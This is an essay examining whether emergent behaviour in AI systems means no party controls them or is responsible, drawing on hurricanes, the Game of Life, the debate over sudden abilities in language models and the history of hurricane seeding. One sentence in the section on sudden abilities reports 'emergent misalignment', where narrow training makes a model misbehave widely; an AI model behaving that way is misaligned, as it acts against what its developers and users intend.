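# Emergent Behaviour in Complex Systems and the Idea of a Single Controlling Party

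## The hurricane comparison and the argument built on it

A complex system, such as the weather, a flock of birds or a stock market, has many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is not a simple sum of what each part does alone. Such systems show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns in the whole that arise from the interaction of the parts and that no part has on its own. A hurricane, for example, has a path and an eye surrounded by a wall of cloud, and it can flatten a town, but nobody planned any of this. It forms where air, water and heat interact in the right way.

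Some people describe large AI systems in similar terms. Engineers write the programs that train these systems, but nobody writes out the resulting abilities, which sometimes surprise the engineers. If AI is like that, then asking who controls it, or who is to blame for its effects, can seem as confused as asking who controls a hurricane.

### Two uses of the comparison

In June 2020 the pseudonymous writer meanderingmoose (2020) compared intelligence to a whirlpool in *Emergence and Control*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Whirlpools form behind a rock in a river, though someone with only the everyday ideas of "river" and "rock" would expect the water to flow cleanly past. Anyone can make a whirlpool by dropping a rock into running water, but controlling one is much harder. Its behaviour depends on the shape of the rock, the depth and speed of the water and other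 factors that combine in complicated ways, so a person who wanted a particular kind of whirlpool would need a mathematical model of how the water produces it. In the writer's view, even holding the diameter at three centimetres would take as complete a model as prescribing everything about the whirlpool.

According to meanderingmoose, the same gap between making and governing appears in a program that recognises cats. The programmer decides how many artificial neurons go in each layer, gives the connections between them random strengths and supplies thousands of labelled pictures. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the connections to make the program's guesses more accurate. The programmer never has to think about whiskers or claws, but also cannot directly remove the finished network's ability to recognise one type of cat, because nobody knows how the network represents that type. The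 programmer can only do so indirectly, by labelling every picture of that type "not a cat" and training the network on those labels. In the post, meanderingmoose treats this as external control and expects people to govern more general AI in a similarly indirect way, through rewards and punishments, much as the law governs human beings.

*You Can't Align a Hurricane*, a January 2026 essay from Axionic, a philosophical project about agency and AI, bases its argument on a contrast between hurricanes and nations. This account of the essay comes from a summary that an AI system studying the project wrote for a site of notes named *Axionic Agency Research*. "Alignment" in AI research usually means getting a system to act as its makers or users intend, but here it means something closer to diplomacy. People can reach agreements with a nation, tell it what they expect, hold it responsible when it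 breaks its word and adjust their response to the offence. The nation may resist or deceive them, but those are political dangers, which leave room for pressure and negotiation.

People cannot negotiate with a hurricane, but they can track and model it, build walls and evacuate towns, so safety depends on prediction and containment. According to the essay, containment works, but it requires more resources and becomes more brittle as the force grows. When it fails, only blunt options remain, such as shutting the system down. The essay favours AI systems that can recognise rules and respond to reasons. If AI stays hurricane-like as its power increases, prediction and containment will have to keep up with it, which will get harder. The summary lists as an open question whether swarms and markets of AI systems would count as forces or as agents.

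The two pieces use natural patterns to make quite different points. The whirlpool illustrates that people can make a thing while understanding too little to govern it, whereas the hurricane raises the question of whether there is anything on the other side to deal with. Neither piece concludes that nobody is responsible for what AI does, and that conclusion would need several more premises.

### What the words "AI system" cover

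A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment of a word at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the others. An algorithm sets these numbers, rather than a person entering them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI, describes this process. Developers first gather and filter a huge body of data. During pre-training, the model then makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples while the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

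The result is a base model with broad knowledge and no particular purpose. Developers then refine it in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples, reward the outputs that people prefer, or reward correct answers in fields such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check them. They typically alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

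An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting without approval for each step. The user usually states the goal in ordinary language. Software called scaffolding connects the model to tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface, and returns the result of each action so that the model can produce the next one. For example, an agent that is asked about flights to Lisbon and has a payment card may buy the ticket, while a chatbot would only reply with text.

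"AI system" can refer to a single model, but it often refers to something larger. In the terms of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and access to the web. The parts can come from different companies, as when a firm builds a customer-service chatbot on a model that another firm trained. People also use the phrase for a multi-agent system, which consists of several AI agents that affect one another. The agents may all belong to one owner, such as a team writing software for a single company, or to many, such as the buying and selling agents of a hundred rival companies in the same market.

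Someone who compares AI to a hurricane could mean a single model or a market of agents, and the interacting parts differ between the two. In a single model, the parts are numbers in a network that a developer trained and stores. In a market, the parts are whole agents, whose owners may never have heard of one another.

### The argument in five steps

People seldom state the argument from emergence to blamelessness in full. The version below is a reconstruction from steps that different people take in different places, and several of those people reject the conclusions of the later steps.

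1. The behaviour of large AI systems is emergent, as a hurricane's is.
2. Nobody chooses emergent behaviour, and nobody can predict it.
3. What nobody chooses or can predict, nobody controls.
4. So large AI systems have no single controlling party.
5. Where nobody controls an outcome, nobody can attribute it to anyone.

Here, control means the ability to bring an outcome into a range one has chosen. It comes in degrees, since a party may be able to start or stop a process, keep it within bounds, steer it, or specify it in detail. A lever is something a party can change that reliably changes the outcome. A controlling party is one person or organisation that holds enough levers over a system to decide the outcomes in question.

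Many people who build AI accept something close to steps 1 and 2. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that developers do not understand how their own creations work. He said that generative AI is grown more than built, a saying he credits to a co-founder, Chris Olah. A gardener picks the species, waters it and puts up a trellis, which settles roughly where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. AI developers likewise choose the network's basic design, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model form from those ingredients. But Amodei does not go on to step 4. The same essay compares AI progress to a bus that people can steer but not stop, and a footnote mentions economies and snowflakes as systems that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle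 though not in detail.

Kim (2024) makes a more formal case for step 1. *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, a short paper for Max Planck Law, matches the usual features of complex systems to neural networks one by one. A network has a great many elements, which are its numerical values. These values influence one another's adjustment during training, under rules that the algorithm sets, and the outputs do not vary in simple proportion to the inputs. The outputs often surprise even the developers. Kim judges the emergence to be weak, which means roughly that the parts and their rules account for all of it.

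The paper also contains step 3, in passing, where Kim summarises the general literature on complex systems and refers to the "limited predictability, and hence control" of emergent phenomena. The word "hence" presents limited control as a consequence of limited predictability without a separate argument, and many readers will not notice the step. But Kim's own conclusion conflicts with the rest of the argument. Kim concludes that people mystify emergence, and that lawyers would do better to examine the human causes of AI outcomes, which have become more dispersed and more distant from the results.

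Years before the current generation of chatbots, the science historian George Dyson gave a version of step 4 in *Childhood's End* (2019). Dyson argues that programmers controlled the machines when they wrote all the instructions. Then machines began to supply instructions to other machines, and services such as search engines and social networks stopped being models of human activity and became part of it. Dyson concludes, "No one is at the controls." For example, once enough drivers use a real-time road map, the map affects the traffic it reports, and the only central model is the traffic itself. This claim is about networks of computers and their users, and it depends little on how anyone trains a model. The essay also describes new "gatekeepers" who rule through the flow of information, so Dyson does not think power has vanished.

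By September 2026 the claim that nobody is in control had become political. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) reports that the public hears it from both companies and governments. AI companies say that only the government can slow them down, the US government says that the market will set the pace, and both point to a race with China. Rhodes, a former White House adviser, calls this powerlessness an illusion and lists measures open to governments, including compulsory safety testing before release. In this version of the claim, the interacting parts are companies and states, and supposedly nobody controls the pace of the industry as a whole.

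Step 5 appears more as a way of explaining failures than as a stated thesis, and its critics describe it most clearly. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the human decisions in every training run and deployment, including decisions about what the system has permission to do. They use "vacuum" to mean a condition in which a system's capacity for consequential action exceeds the means of attributing responsibility for it. Salvaggio (2026) makes a related complaint in *The System From Nowhere*, arguing that the habit of talking about AI as a force that emerged spontaneously leaves the companies and workers behind a system out of the story.

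### Five words to keep apart

The argument is that unplanned and unpredictable behaviour is also uncontrolled, and therefore unattributable. "Nobody controls it" can easily turn into "nobody could control it", which adds a fifth property, uncontrollable. A hurricane seems to have all five, so it is a poor case for telling them apart. Dyson's road map gives a better one. Suppose roadworks narrow a main road, a navigation app starts sending drivers around them, and a quiet residential street fills with cars at half past five every weekday.

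No one intended the queue. The drivers wanted to get home, the app's designers wanted to shorten journeys and the council wanted to mend the road.

An outcome is unpredictable when nobody can tell in advance what will happen, at the level of detail that matters for the purpose. The queue is predictable for residents' purposes, because they know when it will come and can move their cars beforehand, though none of them could list the vehicles in it. The definition has to include the level of detail because the same thing can be predictable at one level and unpredictable at another. An experienced kayaker on the river expects whirlpools behind a rock without knowing how large they will be.

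The queue is also uncontrolled, at least for now, since nobody is keeping the number of cars within a range they have chosen. Whether it is uncontrollable depends on what people are able to do, and it is not, because the council could put a bollard across one end of the street and the app company could take the street off its suggested routes. Neither has done so. Since two separate parties could act, it is a further question whether either is a single controlling party.

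The queue can also be attributed to causes. Causal attribution means finding which events or actions made an outcome happen or made it more likely, and by how much. A traffic engineer could compare the street before and after the roadworks began, or compare evenings when the app was working with one when it was out of service. No individual driver produced the queue, but the engineer could still say how much of it came from the app's directions and how much from the narrowed road.

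Even a complete causal account of the queue would not settle who is morally or legally responsible for it. The council helped to cause the queue by mending the road but may owe the residents nothing. Responsibility can also exist without close control. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay for a bite that happened while the owner was out. Someone who says that nobody can "attribute" an AI system's effects to anyone may mean that the causes cannot be found or that no one is responsible, and the wording of step 5 allows both readings.

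## What it means for behaviour to be emergent

Step 1 of the argument is that large AI systems behave emergently, and step 2 is that nobody chooses or can predict such behaviour. Both steps depend on what "emergent" means, and philosophers, complexity scientists and AI researchers use the word differently. On some definitions emergent behaviour is hard to predict, while on another it is easier to predict than the behaviour of the parts.

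### Strong and weak emergence

Emergent things depend on their parts yet seem partly independent of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado, which at any moment depends on the air and debris in it, though a person can understand tornadoes quite well without knowing any particle physics. Philosophers disagree about how independent emergent things really are.

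In strong emergence, the whole has causal powers that do not follow from the parts and their rules, so someone who knew everything about the parts and had unlimited computing power still could not work out what the whole would do. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad thought chemical compounds were like this, because chemists could not deduce a compound's properties from those of its elements. Quantum mechanics soon began to explain chemical bonds, and strong emergence lost much of its appeal. Its defenders now point most often to conscious experience.

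*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) accepts that strong emergence is logically possible but calls it "uncomfortably like magic". If a power of the whole is not the combined effect of what the parts can do, it is hard to see where it comes from, and nothing else in science works that way. Bedau also complains that scientists have had no use for the idea, and that its supporters kept citing the same work on embryos and consciousness, then about 25 years old. Strong emergence need not contradict physics, since the basic laws take forces as inputs and could in principle take one more, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no clear evidence for any such force.

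Bedau proposes a more modest idea. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the system's external conditions, but can be derived only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting arrangement and anything that later enters from outside. To simulate the system, a person or computer applies the rules to every part, then applies them again to the result, and repeats this until the moment of interest. Predicting further ahead therefore takes more steps. A savings account with a fixed interest rate doesn't need simulation, because one formula gives the balance in year 50 without the balances for years 1 to 49.

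Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is live or dead and has eight neighbours. Only two rules apply at each step. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three.

Some patterns are easy to follow. Three live cells in a horizontal row become a vertical row at the next step and a horizontal row again at the one after, so anyone can say what they will look like after a million steps. The R pentomino, which has only five live cells, is much less obliging. Here are its first two steps, with live cells marked "#":

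```
start        step 1       step 2

. . . .      . . . .      . . # .
. . # #      . # # #      . # # .
. # # .      . # . .      # . . #
. . # .      . # # .      . # # .
```

At the first step the middle cell of the pattern dies, because it has four live neighbours. The other four cells survive, and two dead cells on the left come alive because each touches exactly three live ones. The pattern now has six live cells, and after the next step it has seven. With patience, a child could work out the later steps by hand on squared paper.

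The pattern spreads and throws off smaller patterns. It might in principle have kept growing for ever, but it settles down after 1,103 steps, leaving debris that fits within an area of 51 by 109 cells. The rules and the starting pattern determined all of this, but people learned it by running the game, and nobody knows a quicker way to find out.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this property computational irreducibility, meaning that no method reaches the outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. It is difficult to prove in a particular case. Bedau says he knows of no proof that the R pentomino has no shortcut, and relies on the fact that nobody has found one. For the Game of Life in general, there is a proof that no single method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down, because patterns in the game can carry out any computation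 that a computer can. This result still allows shortcuts for individual patterns.

This kind of emergence is enough to explain hurricanes and software. Meteorologists simulate storms from equations for the movement of air, water and heat, without adding any force specific to storms. A trained language model is itself a calculation. Havlík (2025) explains in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a network with fixed weights should in theory always give the same output for the same input. Chatbots' replies vary because developers add random choices, and small rounding differences in the hardware can also have an effect.

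Havlík nevertheless argues that the abilities of these models are genuinely emergent, in the same sense as other complex natural phenomena, and describes emergent phenomena as "brute empirical facts". Havlík argues this partly from how sensitive networks are during training. Changing one starting weight by about a ten-billionth can alter the finished network as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. Havlík compares this with the weather, where tiny differences also grow. But Havlík attributes the abilities to the combined contributions of the artificial neurons and says that predicting them is practically impossible, which is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible in principle. This is a good case for weak emergence, which is all that step 1 requires.

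Step 2 does not follow from it. Bedau points out that anyone with the rules and all the external conditions can predict a weakly emergent state with certainty by simulating the system. The external conditions can be hard to get, though. In a closed system such as the Game of Life, they are only the starting pattern, but a chatbot's behaviour over the next month depends on what millions of people will type into it.

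Even then, people may be able to predict the general pattern. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. People usually can't tell by looking at a random starting arrangement whether it will soon produce a glider, but an experimenter who runs enough of them can measure how often this happens, and finds that most do. Bedau also describes a simulated world in which creatures search for food and pass on their genes, including a gene for their own mutation rate. No rule set the rate, yet natural selection repeatedly brought it down to between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. When the experimenters scrambled the other genes of the whole population, the rate rose and later fell back, as they had expected from their hypothesis about evolution.

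### Whether the word explains anything

In a 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that calling something emergent does not explain it. He suggests deleting the word from the claim that human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing. The claim that intelligence is a product of neurons firing is just as informative. Replacing "emergent" with "magical" makes no difference either, because neither word helps anyone predict anything. People may still feel that they have an explanation and stop looking for one.

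This is a fair criticism of much talk about AI. If a model turns out to be able to unscramble words, calling the ability emergent doesn't explain it or help predict what the next model will do. But Yudkowsky doesn't object to saying that one thing emerges from another if the speaker goes on to describe how. For example, the rules of the Game of Life, applied 1,103 times, explain the size of the R-pentomino's debris.

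Bedau's term also has content that "magical" lacks. It applies to the R pentomino but not to the blinking row of three cells, and finding a shortcut for predicting the R pentomino's behaviour would show that the term was wrong there. It describes how hard it is to work out the behaviour of the whole from the parts, which is useful to know but cannot replace an account of the parts.

### Emergence as a simpler description

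Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that emergence requires a new, shorter description of a system, one that leaves out the details of the parts but still predicts what the system will do. The quantities in such a description are called macro-variables. A litre of water contains about thirty trillion trillion molecules, each with its own position and speed, but an engineer can predict how water will flow through a pipe from a few bulk quantities such as pressure and mass. Economists, with less success, use interest rates and unemployment to forecast a recession without following every household.

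The Game of Life has shorter descriptions of this kind too. After four steps a glider has its original shape again and has moved one cell along a diagonal. A player who sees one in open space therefore knows, without simulating anything, that it will be 1,000 cells away after 4,000 steps. Patterns called glider guns emit gliders at regular intervals, and patterns called eaters destroy them. Conway proved that people could combine gliders, guns and eaters into the logic circuits of a working computer. Someone who lays out such a circuit has chosen its emergent behaviour in advance, contrary to the first half of step 2.

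The two definitions are compatible. It may take a simulation to discover that the cells produce a glider, but predicting what the glider does after that takes only a short calculation. Under Krakauer and colleagues' definition, though, emergence reduces the computation needed for prediction. It also makes control easier, because high-level descriptions "provide levers for control and design". Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics, for example. If nothing were emergent, anyone who wanted to change the world would have to intervene on its smallest components.

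By this definition, a complicated system that nobody can summarise is less emergent than one with a few reliable macro-variables. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who looked inside one of the company's language models and found that, apparently, only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe its mechanisms faithfully. If so, the model is hard to understand partly because it has too little emergence of this kind, or because nobody has yet found the right macro-variables.

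Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish systems by where their structure comes from. In what they call a knowledge-out system, structure comes from the interaction of many simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure. This is a collective property of its silicon and oxygen atoms, and nobody designed or selected the atoms to produce it. Hurricanes are also knowledge-out systems.

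A knowledge-in system gets much of its structure from a complicated environment, through evolution, learning or training that adjusts the parts individually. Brains and economies are examples, and Krakauer and colleagues also include language models and flocks of birds. A flock can avoid an obstacle together because each bird has evolved to keep its distance from its neighbours, match their direction and stay close to the group.

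The comparison in step 1 now looks weaker. A hurricane and a language model may both be weakly emergent, but a hurricane has no training data. The model's abilities depend heavily on text that people wrote, which a developer collected and used to train the model towards a target. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed it in. For a knowledge-in system, they want evidence from inside the network that it has formed simpler internal variables and uses them.

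One candidate for emergence is OthelloGPT, a small model that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which it had never seen. Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence provocative but incomplete. A later study suggested that the representation was closer to many separate rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model used this representation to predict moves.

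### The dispute over sudden abilities

AI researchers often mean something else by emergence. They may use the word for any behaviour that nobody trained for, as in "emergent misalignment", where training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave more widely. The best-known usage comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. This usage depends on comparing models of increasing size, and does not involve simulation or macro-variables.

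Researchers already knew that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly as models grow, but specific skills seemed to behave differently. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which models did little better than guessing up to a certain size and then improved sharply. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the trend from smaller models.

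The standard example of emergent behaviour in language models is adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) takes these figures from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022).

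In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring produced most of these jumps. An answer to a sum normally counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* digits, the chance of a fully correct answer is roughly

*accuracy ≈ p^L*

On sums with three-digit answers, a model that gets 22% of digits right will get about 1% of answers right, since 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.01. With 43% of digits right it will get about 8%, and with 93%, about 80%. These digit rates were calculated backwards from the scores for illustration, but they show how a fairly steady improvement can look like a leap. Multiplying the rates this way assumes that errors on different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they are not, but found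 that the formula still reproduced the shape of the published curves.

They then tested the idea on multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave partial credit to the same outputs, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models, and found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under just two measures. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option first.

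Critics have questioned whether partial credit measures the right thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 scores well because only one digit is wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. Someone who needs correct sums cares about the strict score, which did rise steeply.

Other researchers have found jumps that remain under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and scored them on multiple-choice exams by how much probability they gave to the right answer. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. This is evidence against the view that scoring explains everything, but it also gives forecasters a quantity to track. Berti and colleagues report that loss predicted performance in this work largely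 regardless of the model's size. Loss behaves rather like a macro-variable, though they also cite two models that matched on a closely related measure but differed greatly in their abilities.

Chance also affects whether an ability seems to emerge suddenly as models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. Around certain sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that mastered the task and one that largely failed. A researcher who trains one model at each size may therefore see performance leap or climb steadily, depending on luck. According to Berti and colleagues, the proportion of successful copies rose smoothly with size, and the two groups remained visible under continuous scoring. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse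 Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps during training to the moment when a model learns which parts of its input to attend to for the task.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives changes in the scoring, the choice of test questions and the wording of the prompt, and whether a mechanism inside the model explains it. The models in the original examples are now very old by the field's standards, but the results still bear on step 2. Some jumps came from the scoring and others seem real. Even among the real ones, the odds of success can change smoothly while the result of a single training run remains uncertain, much as with gliders in the Game of Life.

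### From unpredictability back to emergence

Some philosophers and social scientists treat unpredictability as a sign of strong emergence. They argue that if nobody could predict a society's behaviour even in principle, that behaviour must involve something beyond the actions of the society's members. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2025) examines three such arguments and finds that none succeeds.

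Lohse first asks what should count as a prediction. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled two types of people living on a grid, each content unless too many neighbours, say over 70%, are of the other type. Fairly separate neighbourhoods form even though nobody demands them. Simulation may be the only way to derive this pattern, and Bedau remarks that some people would refuse to call a simulated result a prediction. Lohse disagrees, because a computer can finish the simulation before the real neighbourhood changes. Much of what scientists call prediction works this way.

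One of the three arguments comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that an organisation's reaction to something like a tax reform depends on internal structures too intricate for any outsider to know. Lohse replies that sociologists do not need to know them all. They find stable patterns across organisations and use these to judge which developments are likely, though they cannot say what a particular organisation will do on a given day. Another argument extends Broad's idea about chemistry to societies, claiming that there are laws of social life that nobody could deduce from knowledge of individuals. Lohse considers this possible but unsupported, since social scientists know far less about individuals than the chemists of the 1920s knew about atoms.

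The remaining argument appeals to chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones. Its supporters cite the evening in November 1989 when a party spokesman's improvised answer at a press conference led to the opening of the Berlin Wall. Lohse objects that a striking story does not establish chaos in the mathematical sense, and that researchers have no uncontroversial example of it in a society. Even the case of stock markets is disputed. The weather is chaotic, yet forecasters can still predict it for a limited time by running many simulations from slightly different starting points.

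## How hurricanes form and what happened when people tried to weaken them

Scientists understand hurricanes far better than they understand language models. They know where a hurricane's energy comes from, can calculate roughly how strong it could become, and can forecast its path days ahead. People have tried to control hurricanes for almost 80 years, first from aircraft and later in computer simulations, but nobody has yet shown that any attempt changed a real hurricane.

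### From warm water to a rotating storm

Around 80 tropical cyclones form each year. Those with sustained winds of at least 33 metres per second (about 119 km/h) are called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. Tropical cyclones need a sea surface warmer than about 26°C and an existing patch of disturbed weather to form, as Emanuel explains in the review *Tropical Cyclones* (2003).

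Water evaporates from the warm sea, taking heat with it. The moist air rises and cools until the vapour condenses into cloud droplets, releasing this latent heat high above the surface. The warmed column of air is lighter than the air around it, so the surface pressure beneath it falls and more air flows in.

Because the Earth rotates, the incoming air curves into a spiral instead of heading straight for the centre. This effect is too weak near the equator, and cyclones seldom form within 5 degrees of it. The air speeds up as it gets closer to the centre, like a skater pulling in their arms. Stronger wind makes more water evaporate, which supplies more heat, lowers the pressure further and strengthens the wind again. The fastest winds usually blow in the eyewall, a ring of tall cloud around the centre. Inside the ring, air sinks and warms, which evaporates the cloud and leaves a clear eye.

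Most disturbances never become hurricanes. Gentry (1970), in *The Hurricane Modification Project*, reports that meteorologists tracked 130 disturbances over warm water in and around the Atlantic in 1967 and 1968, and only 13 became hurricanes. One reason is that showers bring cool air down to the surface, which works against the loop, so a weak disturbance tends to die out. Emanuel considers hurricane formation the most vexing part of the subject.

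### The hurricane as a heat engine

A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, releases some of it at a lower temperature and turns the rest into motion. Emanuel (2006), in *Hurricanes*, describes a mature hurricane as an almost perfect example. Air spirals inwards over the sea and gains heat at a nearly constant temperature, then rises through the eyewall, expanding and cooling. High up and far from the centre, it loses heat to space as infrared radiation, then sinks and warms as the pressure on it increases. In real storms, the air flowing out at the top mixes into other weather systems, so the closed cycle is a simplification.

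A hurricane's winds have a maximum speed. The sea supplies heat at a rate proportional to *vE*, where *v* is the wind speed near the surface and *E* is the gap between the heat and moisture in the air there and what the air would hold in equilibrium with the sea. Friction drains the wind's energy at a rate proportional to *v³*. If the wind speed doubles, the heat supply doubles but the loss grows eightfold, so at some speed the two must balance. Friction also turns the lost energy back into heat, and the storm reuses part of it.

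Let *Ts* be the temperature of the sea and *To* the temperature of the air flowing out at the top, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The engine can turn at most a fraction *(Ts − To)/Ts* of its heat into motion. In a steady storm, therefore,

*(Ts − To)/Ts × (vE + v³) = v³*

and rearranging gives

*v² = (Ts − To)/To × E*

This version assumes that heat and momentum cross the sea surface equally easily. Emanuel assumed this because he lacked good measurements in very strong winds.

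Suppose the sea is at 27°C (300 K) and the outflow at −73°C (200 K), so the fraction in the last formula is 100/200, or 0.5. A reasonable value of *E* for tropical air about four-fifths saturated with vapour is 13,000 joules per kilogram. Then *v²* is 6,500 and *v* is about 81 metres per second, or 290 km/h. These are round numbers for illustration, but the answer is realistic. When Typhoon Sepat was off the Philippines in August 2007, Emanuel's daily map gave a limit of 77 to 85 metres per second there, according to Discover's *Understanding hurricane speed limits* (2007). Most storms stay below their limit because the wind stirs up cold water and dry air gets into the core.

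A few macro-variables therefore summarise much about a hurricane. Besides the temperatures and moisture in the formula, wind shear is important. This is the difference between the winds at low and high altitudes. Hurricanes form only where shear is small, and strong shear can weaken an existing one. The path depends mainly on the surrounding wind, which carries the storm along.

Krakauer and colleagues argued that such high-level descriptions provide levers for control, but for hurricanes they mostly haven't. In theory, sea temperature would be an excellent lever. Emanuel calculates that cooling the water under a storm by 2.5°C would, in average tropical conditions, bring *E* to zero. If *E* falls in proportion, cooling of just 1°C would reduce the wind in the example from 81 to about 62 metres per second. But *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide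 and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that artificial cooling would have to cover around 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, and nobody has a way to do that.

### The storm that struck Savannah

The first attempts to weaken hurricanes used a much smaller intervention. Clouds can contain supercooled water, which remains liquid below 0°C until it touches something it can freeze onto. In 1946 Vincent Schaefer, a researcher at General Electric, found that dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) made supercooled water freeze. The company and the US military then set up Project Cirrus to drop dry ice into clouds, a technique called seeding.

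On 13 October 1947 the project seeded a hurricane that had crossed Florida and was moving out into the Atlantic. *70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment*, a history by the US weather and oceans agency NOAA, says the crew wanted "just to see what would happen". A bomber scattered 36 kilograms of crushed dry ice along more than 160 kilometres, then dropped two loads of 23 kilograms into one large cloud. Some of the clouds changed shape, and the aircraft returned to base.

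The next day the scientists had trouble finding the storm. It had turned about 135 degrees to the left, was heading west and was getting stronger. On 15 October it struck Savannah, Georgia. One person died, and the damage in Georgia and South Carolina came to $2 million.

The public blamed the scientists, and people threatened to sue. Irving Langmuir, the Nobel laureate who headed the project, made matters worse by announcing that he was "99% sure" the seeding had changed the storm's course. The head of the Weather Bureau disagreed and asked three of its meteorologists to look for an unseeded hurricane that had followed a similar track. They found one, and the threats eventually faded.

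The comparison showed that a hurricane could turn like that without dry ice, but not that this one had done so. Later investigations provided better evidence, finding that the storm had begun to turn before the aircraft seeded it (Marquardt, 2016, in *Benchmarks*). Weather Modification History, an educational site, links the turn to a large ridge of high pressure in the upper atmosphere.

Marquardt also mentions an estimate that a hurricane releases as much heat each day as 400 hydrogen bombs of 20 megatons, which makes 80 kilograms of dry ice seem insignificant. This argument is weaker than the one from timing, because small disturbances can grow in a chaotic atmosphere, and researchers have since tried to make use of that. The timing argument is stronger because the dry ice could not have caused a turn that had already begun.

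### Project Stormfury

The US government returned to hurricane seeding with a test on Hurricane Esther in 1961 and formally set up Project Stormfury the following year. This time scientists had a hypothesis about how seeding could weaken a storm. If aircraft dropped silver iodide into the clouds just outside the eyewall, supercooled water there would freeze and release heat. The clouds would grow and compete with the eyewall for moist air, and a new eyewall would form further out. The winds would then slow, as a spinning skater does when stretching out their arms. In a computer model, seeding reduced the strongest winds by about 15%. Even a 10% reduction would have been worthwhile, because damage rises steeply with wind speed.

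With Savannah in mind, the project chose its storms carefully. According to Senesac's *Almost Science Fiction*, a history for the National Weather Service, a suitable hurricane had to be intense, have a well-formed eye, be within range of the aircraft and have less than a 10% chance of reaching land within a day. After Hurricane Beulah in 1963, the team waited until August 1969 for another suitable storm.

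That storm was Hurricane Debbie. Thirteen aircraft took part, and on each of two days five of them flew across the eye at about 10 kilometres, about two hours apart. Each dropped 208 burning canisters, starting in the far side of the eyewall and continuing outwards, and released about 25 kilograms of silver iodide in two or three minutes. Other aircraft measured the winds from before the first seeding until about six hours after the last.

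| Date | Strongest wind before seeding | Strongest wind after the last seeding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 1969 | 182 km/h | 126 km/h | −31% |
| 20 August 1969 | 183 km/h | 156 km/h | −15% |

The storm appeared to weaken on the days it was seeded and regained its strength on 19 August, when nobody seeded it. Gentry, who directed the project, found this very encouraging but admitted that nobody knew whether the seeding had caused the drops. To judge how unusual the changes were, he looked at 502 periods of similar length in other tropical cyclones. Only 9% of them had a rise in central pressure as fast as Debbie's on 18 August.

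Stormfury seeded only one more hurricane, Ginger in 1971. In all, the project seeded four storms on eight days, and on four of those days the winds fell by 10% to 30%. The scientists attributed the lack of response on the other days to badly executed seeding or unsuitable storms, so those days hardly counted against the hypothesis, even though the days when the winds fell counted in its favour.

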